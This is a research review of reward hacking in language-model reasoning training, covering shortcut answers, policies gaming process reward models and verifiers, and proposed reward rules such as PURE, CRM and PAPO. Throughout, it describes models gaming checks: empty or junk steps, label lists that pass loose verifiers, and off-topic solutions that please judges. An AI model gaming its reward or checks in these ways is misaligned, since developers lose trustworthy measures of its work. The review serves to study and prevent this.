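When the team told three of the models to derive the answer or decline, the strictest instructions cut the hack rate from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both right and clean fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from hacks.

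Ordinary step checking is bad at telling these shortcuts from legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues took solutions with right answers and ran a checker that looks for wrong steps. It flagged about 85% of the hacks, but also 53% of the legitimate solutions, because of small slips. It can also miss a hack, since a model can skip the derivation and find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval, without making a mistake.

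Ren and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes causes this behaviour, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up when only the answer counts. They offer this as a conjecture, "without claiming causality", and say the natural next step is a controlled training experiment. Their figures don't clearly support the conjecture. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, had the highest rate of shortcuts. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones, while Claude Opus improved over three versions and then got worse.

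### When guessing is a legitimate method

Scientists and mathematicians often guess an answer and then prove it. Ren and colleagues allow this if testing candidates is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive, but it is hard to tell which solutions qualify. For example, one problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched.

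Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it uses search instead of the intended number theory. Yet every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so a matching product of primes proves the answer. An auditor who checked only whether the working proves the answer would accept it.

The rates can also change a lot with the choice of auditor. On the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46%, while Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%. A majority vote flagged 29.5%, and a unanimous vote flagged 22%.

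For someone overseeing a model, being able to confirm the answer from the working matters more than the elegance of the method. A reader can do this with the search for primes but not with the jump from −827 to 73.

### Why answer rewards might favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer rewards improve reasoning even though they never look at it. Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so GRPO should reinforce it. With a large group of answers, the average advantage for a type of reasoning is

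(q − μ) / σ

where q is how often that type gives a right answer, μ is the policy's overall success rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 30% of solutions are sound, and 80% of the sound ones reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the unsound ones. The mean reward μ is then 0.38, and the standard deviation σ is about 0.49. Sound reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.87, and unsound reasoning gets −0.37. But the same formula applies to any particular habit. If memorized answers are right 90% of the time, recalling them gets +1.07, more than sound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce bad reasoning in such exceptional cases.

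They also trained Qwen2.5-32B with rewards for right answers and used a smaller model to judge its reasoning. On the training problems, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily, though many flawed solutions remained. Ding and colleagues saw no such improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the reasoning behind about 30% of right answers remained flawed as accuracy rose. Neither result suggests that the reasoning behind right answers got worse overall, but as Qwen2.5-Math-7B got more answers right, more flawed solutions earned full reward.

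### Runs that differ only in the reward

Rewards for right answers might teach bad reasoning, or they might merely fail to remove bad reasoning the model already had. To tell which, researchers need to compare training runs that differ only in the reward and examine the starting model.

Ding and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter policies, one with an ordinary answer reward and one with a reward that gave a right answer 0 instead of 1 if a 4-billion-parameter judge found flaws in its reasoning. Wrong answers earned −1 in both runs. People then checked 60 right answers from each policy and found flawed reasoning in 15 from the ordinary run and 9 from the run with the penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher with the penalty, at 42.4% compared with 38.9%. The penalty seems to help, but the sample is small and the result doesn't show that answer rewards caused the flaws.

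Other experiments measured different effects of answer rewards:

- *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a separate model could recover the answer from the policy's reasoning. On 17 tasks, this became harder after training on answers.
- *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight given to matching a reference line of reasoning in logic tasks. With no such weight, training left policies worse than before at abductive problems, which require working back to an explanation. A weight of 20% reversed the decline.

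*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that rewarding answers can teach a shortcut. In its tasks, a model reads descriptions of trains and must write a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains carrying a red car". A loose check tests only whether the output labels the listed trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the label for each train, such as "train 0 goes east". A stricter check renames the trains, which makes such lists fail but doesn't affect real rules. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the check. The model trained with the loose check increasingly wrote outputs that passed only that check, while the one trained with the stricter check hardly ever did. The remedy was to check the output better, without scoring the reasoning steps.

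Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, got a different result with code. One group of small models trained on about three tests per problem, and the other on roughly a hundred different tests. The smaller suites rewarded some wrong programs. In the main model family, close to half of the programs that passed the smaller suites but failed the larger ones were truly wrong, while many of the others failed because of quirks in the tests. But the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On new problems, the models trained on more tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher.

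The two results may differ because the train shortcut is easier to reuse. Listing the trains works on every problem of that kind, so a policy that learns to do it can keep doing it. A weak set of code tests accepts particular wrong programs for one problem, and learning those helps little on the next. Zhang's models were also very small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or one trained for longer might still learn a general trick.

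## What happens when a policy is trained to please a step scorer

Most evidence for step scores comes from tests in which a reward model chose among finished answers. Training is a harder test because the policy keeps changing and may start to write text unlike the scorer's training data. Guo and colleagues said hacking was inevitable when DeepSeek trained on a learned step scorer, but they gave no measurements. Other teams have trained policies on step scores and checked whether accuracy rose with the reward.

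### High scores, almost no right answers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems from AIME 2024. The only reward was the score from a process reward model. One run used a Skywork scorer with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other a Qwen scorer with 7 billion. The Skywork scorer estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the team used its score for the last step. The Qwen scorer looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score for any step.

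With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy on the same 30 AIME 2024 problems peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one right answer. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A scorer that looks for mistakes doesn't penalize that sentence, because it contains none. GRPO learns from score differences among answers to the same problem, so once the answers are identical and score the same, the policy gets no reward signal to change.

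### How much of the gain was style

The policy's reasoning may have improved during the Skywork run in ways that didn't yet produce right answers. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again. If the policy had earned its reward through better reasoning, the rewording should have made little difference to the scores.

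| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the average reward by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rewording removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that, so the share of the gain that depended on the wording was

0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, but accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so this doesn't mean the mathematics improved. A reworded solution keeps its length, order and confident conclusion, and the scorer may reward any of these.

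The test also lacks a control, because the team gives no score for reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording lowers scores in general, 43% is too high. Their other experiments suggest this effect is small. When they reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from a larger Skywork scorer fell by only 0.02 on average.

That figure comes from tests on fixed text, with no training involved. The team took solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the first error, and used GPT-4o to edit either the solution or the question. The score should have stayed the same after edits that kept the meaning, and dropped sharply after edits that broke the reasoning or its connection with the question. The table gives the average change in score for five of the eight kinds of edit.

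| Edit | Qwen scorer (7B) | Skywork scorer (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues contradict themselves about what happens when a solution is paired with a different question. In their text, the Skywork score drops, most often by about 0.8, and the Qwen score hardly changes. In their table of averages, the Qwen score changes more. It is therefore unclear which scorer is better at detecting the mismatch. The table's two columns are also hard to compare, because one uses the lowest step score and the other uses the last.

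Their conclusion that current process reward models are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers" is too strong for the Qwen scorer, which cut its score by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. A model that judged only fluency would not have done that. Yet the policy needed fewer than 100 steps to find an answer that the Qwen scorer rated as perfect. Testing the scorer only on edited solutions would have given a developer little warning of this.

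### The rule for combining scores shapes the hack

The collapse into one sentence happens partly because the reward is the lowest step score, which adding a step can never raise. If a policy writes an opening sentence that scores 1.0 and then four solution steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, its reward drops from 1.0 to 0.4. A policy that often makes mistakes therefore gets a higher reward by stopping after the opening.

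Adding up the step scores creates the opposite incentive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained another 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. It earned 5 for a right answer, plus the sum of its step scores. The scorer had learned from completions, by the *Math-Shepherd* recipe. In one example, the policy had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote five sensible-looking steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then kept adding steps of a single word or an emoji. Three of these junk steps scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. Because even these low scores are positive, each step adds to the reward, and at 0.15 each, 34 junk steps earn more than a right answer. The total for this solution came to 146.

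| Reward for the whole solution | What pays | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | More steps | Long strings of one-word steps |
| Lowest step score | Fewer steps, with no visible mistake | One empty opening sentence |
| Last step score | An ending that looks promising | Elaborate but flawed solutions |

These runs also used different scorers, so the rule is not the only possible cause. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares scorers under a single rule, an approximate minimum. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, built two scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter language model, using the same solutions from OpenAI's PRM800K. One learned from the human step labels, while the other learned without labels, from the probabilities the language model gave to each step being right or wrong.

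Qwen2.5-7B trained with the first scorer began to produce empty or almost empty replies after about 30 iterations. With the second scorer, after about 100 iterations, the policy began to write one correct step towards a solution and stop. For example, when asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that this gives two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and the scorer gave this reply 0.99.

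To find out why the two scorers failed differently, the EPFL team trained a third, using the same ordinary method as the first but labels produced by the second. The empty replies disappeared, so the weakness seems to have come from the pattern of the human labels and not from the training method. The policy still exploited the scorer, this time by writing its whole solution as one long step. Such a solution can be correct, as it was in the example the team printed. But a scorer given only one step can't show where the reasoning went wrong, and works much like an outcome reward model.

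### Would a better policy or a bigger scorer help?

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly solve any AIME problems, which limits what the *Reward Under Attack* result can show. Tiwari and colleagues did not train comparison policies that were rewarded for correct answers, or by an outcome reward model or a pairwise preference model. A policy rewarded for correct answers might also have stayed near zero, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can hack these step scorers, but it does not show that step scorers are worse than the alternatives.

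A weak policy also makes any flaw in a scorer more damaging. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, show this for best-of-N. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and also a share α of the wrong ones, and the policy is right with probability p. As N grows, the chance that the selected answer is right approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With α = 0.5, a policy that is right 70% of the time can reach about 82% accuracy, but one that is right 3% of the time can reach only about 6%, because nearly everything the judge accepts from it is wrong. More samples don't help in either case.

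The formula covers verdicts on whole answers, but scorers are often lenient on individual steps too. Agrawal and colleagues tested the same Qwen scorer on PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps. It accepted 69% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4% of the right ones. They attribute this leniency partly to the scorer's training, since most labelled steps are correct even in solutions that fail. In PRM800K, where most solutions end in a wrong answer, 73% of labelled steps are correct.

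They argue that accepting wrong steps is much more harmful than rejecting right ones, which merely slows the search down. For best-of-N, that follows from the mathematics. For training it is less clear. If a developer trains a policy to maximize its score while penalizing KL divergence from a reference model, the ideal result is

new probability of a step ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Take a right step and a wrong one that were equally likely at first, and a scorer that rates the wrong one 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the wrong step ends up exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the right one. Only the difference between the scores matters here, so it makes no difference whether the scorer overrated the wrong step or underrated the right one.

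The EPFL experiments are a fairer test than the AIME runs. The policies could solve many of their training problems, which came from the harder levels of MATH, and the scorers were two to nine times larger than the policies. The team also trained copies of each policy using a check of the final answer as the reward. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer check | Scorer trained on human labels | Scorer trained without labels |
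|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%, before collapse | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6%, before collapse |

A more capable policy and a larger scorer did not prevent hacking. Every policy trained on the human-labelled scorer collapsed, two of them in fewer than 50 iterations. Adding an answer check for a tenth of the data did not prevent the collapse, and in one run it came sooner. Policies can also hack judges that score whole answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that collapsed into generic opening phrases because a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

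The table also contains the best evidence for training on step scores. Two of the policies trained on the label-free scorer for all 532 iterations without any sign of hacking, and both did better than copies trained on the answer check. Even the human-labelled scorer improved the smallest policy before the collapse. Hacking is therefore not inevitable in a run of this length, although it might still have appeared in a longer one.

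The figures marked "before collapse" come from the last saved version of the policy that still worked, so they assume that someone was monitoring training. That is reasonable for these runs, because the replies suddenly became very short and the KL divergence from the original policy jumped. A developer could have noticed both changes without knowing any of the right answers.

None of the policies in these experiments has more than 7 billion parameters. A far stronger policy would have less need to cheat on school competition problems, but it might also exploit scorer flaws that these models never found. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* doesn't resolve this. After GRPO training with the Qwen scorer, its 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 31% of grade-school problems and none from AIME. With a scorer that Agrawal and colleagues had retrained to accept fewer wrong steps, it solved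 43% of the grade-school problems and again none from AIME. They don't report the policy's scores before training, so the results show that training with the retrained scorer worked better, but not that training with either scorer improved the policy.

### A slow decline that the score does not reveal

A policy can also get worse while it still appears to work. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained agents to play ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. An agent has at most 30 actions to complete a task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and it acts by typing commands like "go to shelf 1". A step here is one turn, in which the agent writes its reasoning and then a command.

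The step scorer estimates how likely the agent is to complete the task after a given action. Choudhury computed its training targets from the agent's attempts. When the agent took the same action in the same situation in several attempts, the target was the average result of those attempts, with later successes counting for less. The agent and the scorer were both built from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. During training, the scorer ranked different replies from the agent, and the agent became more likely to write the higher-ranked ones.

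In one run, with a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate climbed to 82%, began to fall after 400 training steps, and ended at 70%. The average step score on validation tasks rose throughout. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern in 2022 for reward models that score whole answers. They measured true quality with another reward model, whereas Choudhury could count completed tasks, so his result cannot come from two reward models sharing the same flaws.

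Choudhury suspected that 10,000 attempts were too few for the scorer to judge unfamiliar situations well. To detect the decline without measuring success, he also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping some would give lower scores once the agent began to exploit the others. All of their scores kept rising, so someone who watched only the scores would have kept training.

The scorer was still useful despite over-optimization. In the main experiment, Choudhury stopped each round of training after a while, collected new attempts from the improved agent, and trained a new scorer on them. The agent's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 65% at the start to 74%, 86% and 88% after the three rounds. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 66% with the same instructions. Each scorer was useful as long as the agent still behaved roughly like the one whose attempts the scorer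 was trained on.

The curve plots the success rate against the number of training steps, rather than against KL divergence as the 2022 curves do, and it comes from a single run. It therefore can't show whether a step scorer goes wrong sooner or later than a preference model would under the same pressure.

### No matched comparison with preference models

To settle that, researchers would have to train two copies of one policy on the same prompts with the same method, one using a step scorer and the other a pairwise preference model. Both reward models would need the same starting model and a similar labelling budget, and the researchers would need a measure of quality that neither reward model had learned from. A non-exhaustive search of the literature found no such experiment.

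Gao, Xu and colleagues came closest. They trained copies of one policy on different rewards and built their outcome reward model and step scorer from the same base model. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers, plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Right answers, plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |

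The step scorer made performance much worse. The 11.2% was measured at the end of the first of five passes through the training data, and performance fell further after that. The outcome model had no effect on performance, probably because the policy already received the true result for each answer.

This is a poor guide to how a preference model would have done. The outcome model had learned to predict whether answers were right, not which ones people liked. It also gave one score per solution, so the policy couldn't raise its score just by writing more, whereas the total of the step scores had no upper limit. When Gao, Xu and colleagues limited that total, accuracy rose to between 30.3% and 31.4%, about the same as or slightly better than with rewards for right answers alone. Most of the damage therefore came from adding up the scores, and a preference model that rated each step separately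 might have led to the same padding.

Choudhury compared two ways of training a step scorer. One scorer learned to predict the chance of success after each action. The other learned from pairs of actions taken in the same situation, with the Bradley–Terry formula that preference models use. Agents trained with either scorer did about equally well, although the second scorer had much less data because few situations came up more than once. Both scorers rated single actions, so the experiment compared training formulas and did not test step scores against whole-answer preferences.

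*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compares two ways of training policies for general requests, outside reasoning tasks. One uses a preference model that scores the whole answer, and the other scores each short segment of text. The segment scores gave better results, and the policy did not simply learn to write longer answers. When the segment model gave only one score per answer, the policy did slightly worse than with the ordinary preference model. The benefit therefore seems to have come from spreading the reward over the answer, not from judging its quality better. The segment scores reflected what people preferred, not whether a reasoning step was correct.

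## Training rules meant to stop step scores being gamed

The collapses in these experiments depended partly on the rule developers used to turn step scores into a reward. Some researchers think this rule is at fault and would change it but keep the scorer. Some reward the lowest step score instead of the total, or make each score depend on the steps before it. Others make the scores cancel out over a solution, or use a check of the final answer to decide when the scores count. The researchers' experiments compare these rules with one another and with answer checks, but not with pairwise preference models.

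### The lowest score instead of the total

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that policies trained on step scores hack them mainly because the scores are added up. The table uses invented scores to show how a total can favour a long wrong solution.

| Solution | Step scores | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | Three steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Long and wrong | Eight steps at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

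PURE uses the lowest step score in a solution as the reward, which also changes which steps get credit. Normally, a step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Under PURE, the worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as their return, because the earlier steps led to it. Steps after the worst one get a return of 0, because they have no effect on the minimum.

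In one wrong solution from the PURE paper's training runs, the first three of nine steps only planned the work. With summed scores, these planning steps had returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while the first wrong calculation had −1.07. The policy therefore learned to plan and not to calculate. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression in another problem, the policy listed seven things to do, ending with "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", and computed nothing. With PURE's rule, every step of the nine-step solution had a slightly negative return, and the first wrong step had the lowest, at −0.32.

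Cheng and colleagues trained a step scorer on OpenAI's human labels and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 problems from MATH. They compared the step scorer with an answer check that used the known answers to all 8,000 problems, and with a combination of the two in which only 800 problems had a known answer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Answer check | PURE, step scores only | PURE, with 800 known answers |
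|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |

Step scores alone did about as well as the answer check. Their reported average of 49.3% looks like a mistake, because the five scores behind it average 48.3%, the same as for the answer check. The combination's 53.3% average depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, where the policy trained on both solved 33 of 40 problems and the one trained on the answer check alone solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0% and the answer check 45.3%. The combination's lead is firmer for the other two policies, at more than three points even without AMC23. Training with step scores also matched the answer check's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

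Summed scores did much worse. Training collapsed at step 25, even with the 800 known answers, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained policy's.

PURE delayed hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used only step scores, the policy eventually learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. In the main run this happened at training step 270. *Reward Under Attack* also found that a policy collapsed into one empty sentence under a lowest-score rule, so adding up scores can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the scorer rating each step from the text up to that point, which means the score for "Thank you." can't reflect that nothing follows it.

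The team's training records, *Logs of PURE*, further weaken the case against summing step scores. When all 8,000 problems had known answers, a policy trained with summed scores remained stable and reached 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for PURE's rule. The choice of rule hardly mattered in that setting, although it mattered a great deal when few answers were known.

A policy can still get around an answer check. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly, so the check accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. The team then stopped rewarding such answers for being correct, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

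### Scores that depend on the earlier steps

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, still add up the step scores but change what the scores mean. Their method is called conditional reward modeling (CRM). For each step t, the reward model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at this step if it hasn't gone wrong before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is

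S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for each step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

Suppose the values of 1 − h for four steps are 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. The rewards are the logarithms of these values: −0.02, −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11. They add up to about −1.09, which is the logarithm of 0.335, the product of the four values. No step's reward can exceed 0, so extra steps cannot raise the total.

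OpenAI's 2023 study used the same product to choose among finished solutions. CRM also ties the product to the final answer when the reward model is trained. For solutions with a right answer, the training penalty is −log S(T), which pushes every h down. For solutions with a wrong answer, it is

−log(1 − S(T)) − log[h(z) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z − 1))]

where z is the step at which the solution went wrong. The first term lowers the solution's overall chance of being right, and the second teaches the model where the error is. The step labels come from *Math-Shepherd*, so CRM also approves of bad steps that still lead to the right answer, such as the cancelled digits in the water tank problem.

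The error labels made the reward model harder to exploit when it was used to choose among solutions. Without them, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 47.0% when it chose from 8 solutions per problem to 38.2% when it chose from 128. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range. With labels for a tenth of the wrong solutions, accuracy was higher than with none but still fell, from 52.4% to 47.6%.

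Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with CRM and several alternatives, including an ordinary process reward model and PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a solution. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Without known answers | With known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | Not applicable | 43.7% |
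| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9% | Not tested |
| PQM | 36.6% | Not tested |
| PRIME (implicit process rewards) | Not applicable | 44.5% |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

CRM without known answers did better than the answer check, which is impressive for a learned reward, but some of the difference is probably noise. On AIME 2024, CRM without known answers solved 13 of the 30 problems and the answer check solved 9, but CRM with known answers solved only 10.

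The training curves show that the policy hacked two of the rival methods, the ordinary process reward model and PQM. With both, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell and the policy's answers became long and repetitive. In one example, the policy set up a problem about an arithmetic sequence, then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over, and finally just "Let" and "Let9". The CRM run showed no such pattern.

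These two competing methods were at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues added up their positive scores, which rewards padding. The team also tried the logarithms of those scores, which are never positive. The policy then hacked the reward by writing very short answers instead, and average accuracy was 35% to 36%. A version of CRM that used 1 − h without the logarithm also failed, at 37%. CRM's stability therefore seems to depend on both the logarithm and the way the model learned h.

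CRM's formula does not rule out PURE's remaining failure, in which the policy writes "Thank you." and stops. That response contains no mistake, so h could be close to 0 and the reward close to 0, its maximum. CRM avoids this only if its reward model assigns a high h to responses that will not lead to a solution, and its training data presumably included few responses like this one.

### Rewards that cancel out

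Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, offers a firmer guarantee. A developer assigns each situation a number, called its potential, that estimates how promising it is. Each step then earns the change in potential on top of the ordinary reward.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
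| Added reward | | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.9 |

If the potential always starts and ends at 0, the rewards that shaping adds to a solution sum to zero regardless of its step scores, because the intermediate potentials cancel as they do in a sum of advantages. A policy that is best for the ordinary reward is therefore still best after shaping.

CRM's derivation uses this theorem with log S(t) as the potential, but doesn't return the potential to zero at the end. The step rewards therefore add up to log S(T), the reward model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In the runs without known answers, the policy had no other reward, so the theorem offered no protection. The good results must come from the quality of the estimate, and a policy could still gain by fooling the reward model.

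Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt shaping to step scores that are not potentials. Their simpler method subtracts the solution's average step score from each of its step scores:

new score = step score − average step score in this solution

Suppose each good step scores 1, each bad step scores −1 and a correct answer adds 1. A wrong solution with eight good steps and one bad one earns 7, while a correct solution with three good steps earns 4. After the subtraction, each solution's step scores add up to zero, so the wrong solution earns 0 and the correct one earns 1. The step scores still affect how credit is divided among the steps.

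Their other method changes the step scores only where necessary. It lowers the scores of a wrong solution until its total is below that of the best correct solution, and raises the scores of correct solutions that would otherwise fall short.

The paper tests both methods on the *VersaPRM* dataset, which has about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. It compares solutions to the same question by their combined reward for steps and answer. With the original step scores, 10.6% of all solutions had the highest reward for their question, and nearly a third of these were wrong. With either method, no wrong solution had the highest reward. The original scores also gave most right solutions less than the highest reward. The paper counts this as an error, but it is less worrying because a developer may well want to prefer one right solution to another.

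Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections on stored solutions and did not train a policy. The test confirmed that the corrections have the effect the mathematics requires, but it did not show that a policy would learn better or faster with them. The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may never reach.

The guarantee that shaping cannot change which policy is best also removes one of the main reasons for scoring steps. Shaping then cannot make a right answer with sound working worth more than one with bad working. Cancelling digits in the water tank problem would earn the same total as dividing properly. This suits a developer who wants step scores only to speed up learning, but not one who wants them to improve the reasoning behind right answers.

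### Judging only the right answers

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, wanted to keep that preference for sound reasoning. Their judge, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, read the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution. It used a short rubric, giving 1 for a fully correct solution, 0.5 for one with gaps or minor errors, and 0 for one with fatal errors. They call this a process reward, although the judge gives a single score for the whole solution.

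GRPO training first used the rubric score as the only reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. The answers then kept getting longer, reaching about 6,500 tokens. Accuracy stagnated, then fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average reward rose to 1.0.

One problem was to find all positive integers n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1. The trained policy started properly, but after about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens it switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it neatly and gave its answer, 2. All three sampled answers switched to the same exercise. Such answers presumably scored highly even though the judge had a reference solution to compare them with. Mang and colleagues trained a policy on rubric scores without such a collapse, but their judge learned from a separate rubric for each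 problem, which unrelated work is less likely to satisfy.

Rewarding only correct final answers caused a different problem. As the policy improved, it more often got all eight of its answers to a problem right, so the share of answers that gave GRPO no learning signal rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then declined. Multiplying the answer reward by the rubric score prevented the decline but raised the peak only to 46.7%.

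PAPO instead computes two advantages and adds them:

total advantage = answer advantage + rubric advantage

The answer advantage is the usual GRPO advantage, computed over all answers to the problem. The rubric advantage compares right answers only with other right answers, and is 0 for wrong ones. The table shows an example with invented scores for a group of four answers.

| Answer | Rubric score | Answer advantage | Rubric advantage | Total |
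|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound working | 1 | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.99 |
| Right, with gaps | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.71 | −0.13 |
| Right, with gaps | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.71 | −0.13 |
| Wrong | Not used | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

A wrong answer can no longer gain anything from a high judge score. Training also slightly discourages right answers that have gaps, because a better one is available. If all four answers are right, the answer advantages are zero, but the policy can still learn from the rubric.

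With this rule, accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3%. Across five base models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat training on the answer check alone in 28 of 30 comparisons. The content of the judge's scores mattered, because other extra signals among right answers did not give the same gains when Tan and colleagues tested them. Random scores gave worse results than the answer check alone. Rewarding longer right answers helped briefly, but accuracy peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. When they rewarded length in wrong answers too, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

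It is less clear how much the reasoning improved. Human raters agreed with the judge on 94.6% of 332 right answers, but those answers came from the base model, before any policy had trained on the judge's scores. PAPO's answers grew to about 4,600 tokens, and 47.7% of them included a check of the result, compared with 22.7% for the policy trained on the answer check, on problems that both solved. The extra length may be useful work, or some of it may be there because the judge scores it highly. Tan and colleagues did not have people look for wrong steps in the trained policy's right answers, which would have measured trace error directly.

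### Using step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when all eight of a policy's answers to a problem are wrong, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from that problem. If some answers are right and some are wrong, it trains on the answer check alone. On hard problems, all eight answers are often wrong. For example, a policy that is right 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

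For these problems, each step's reward is the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the average over all steps in the group. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks, with and without the restriction to failed groups. Training with the answer check alone reached 24.8%.

| Step reward | Used on every problem | Used only when all answers fail |
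|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of later step scores (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

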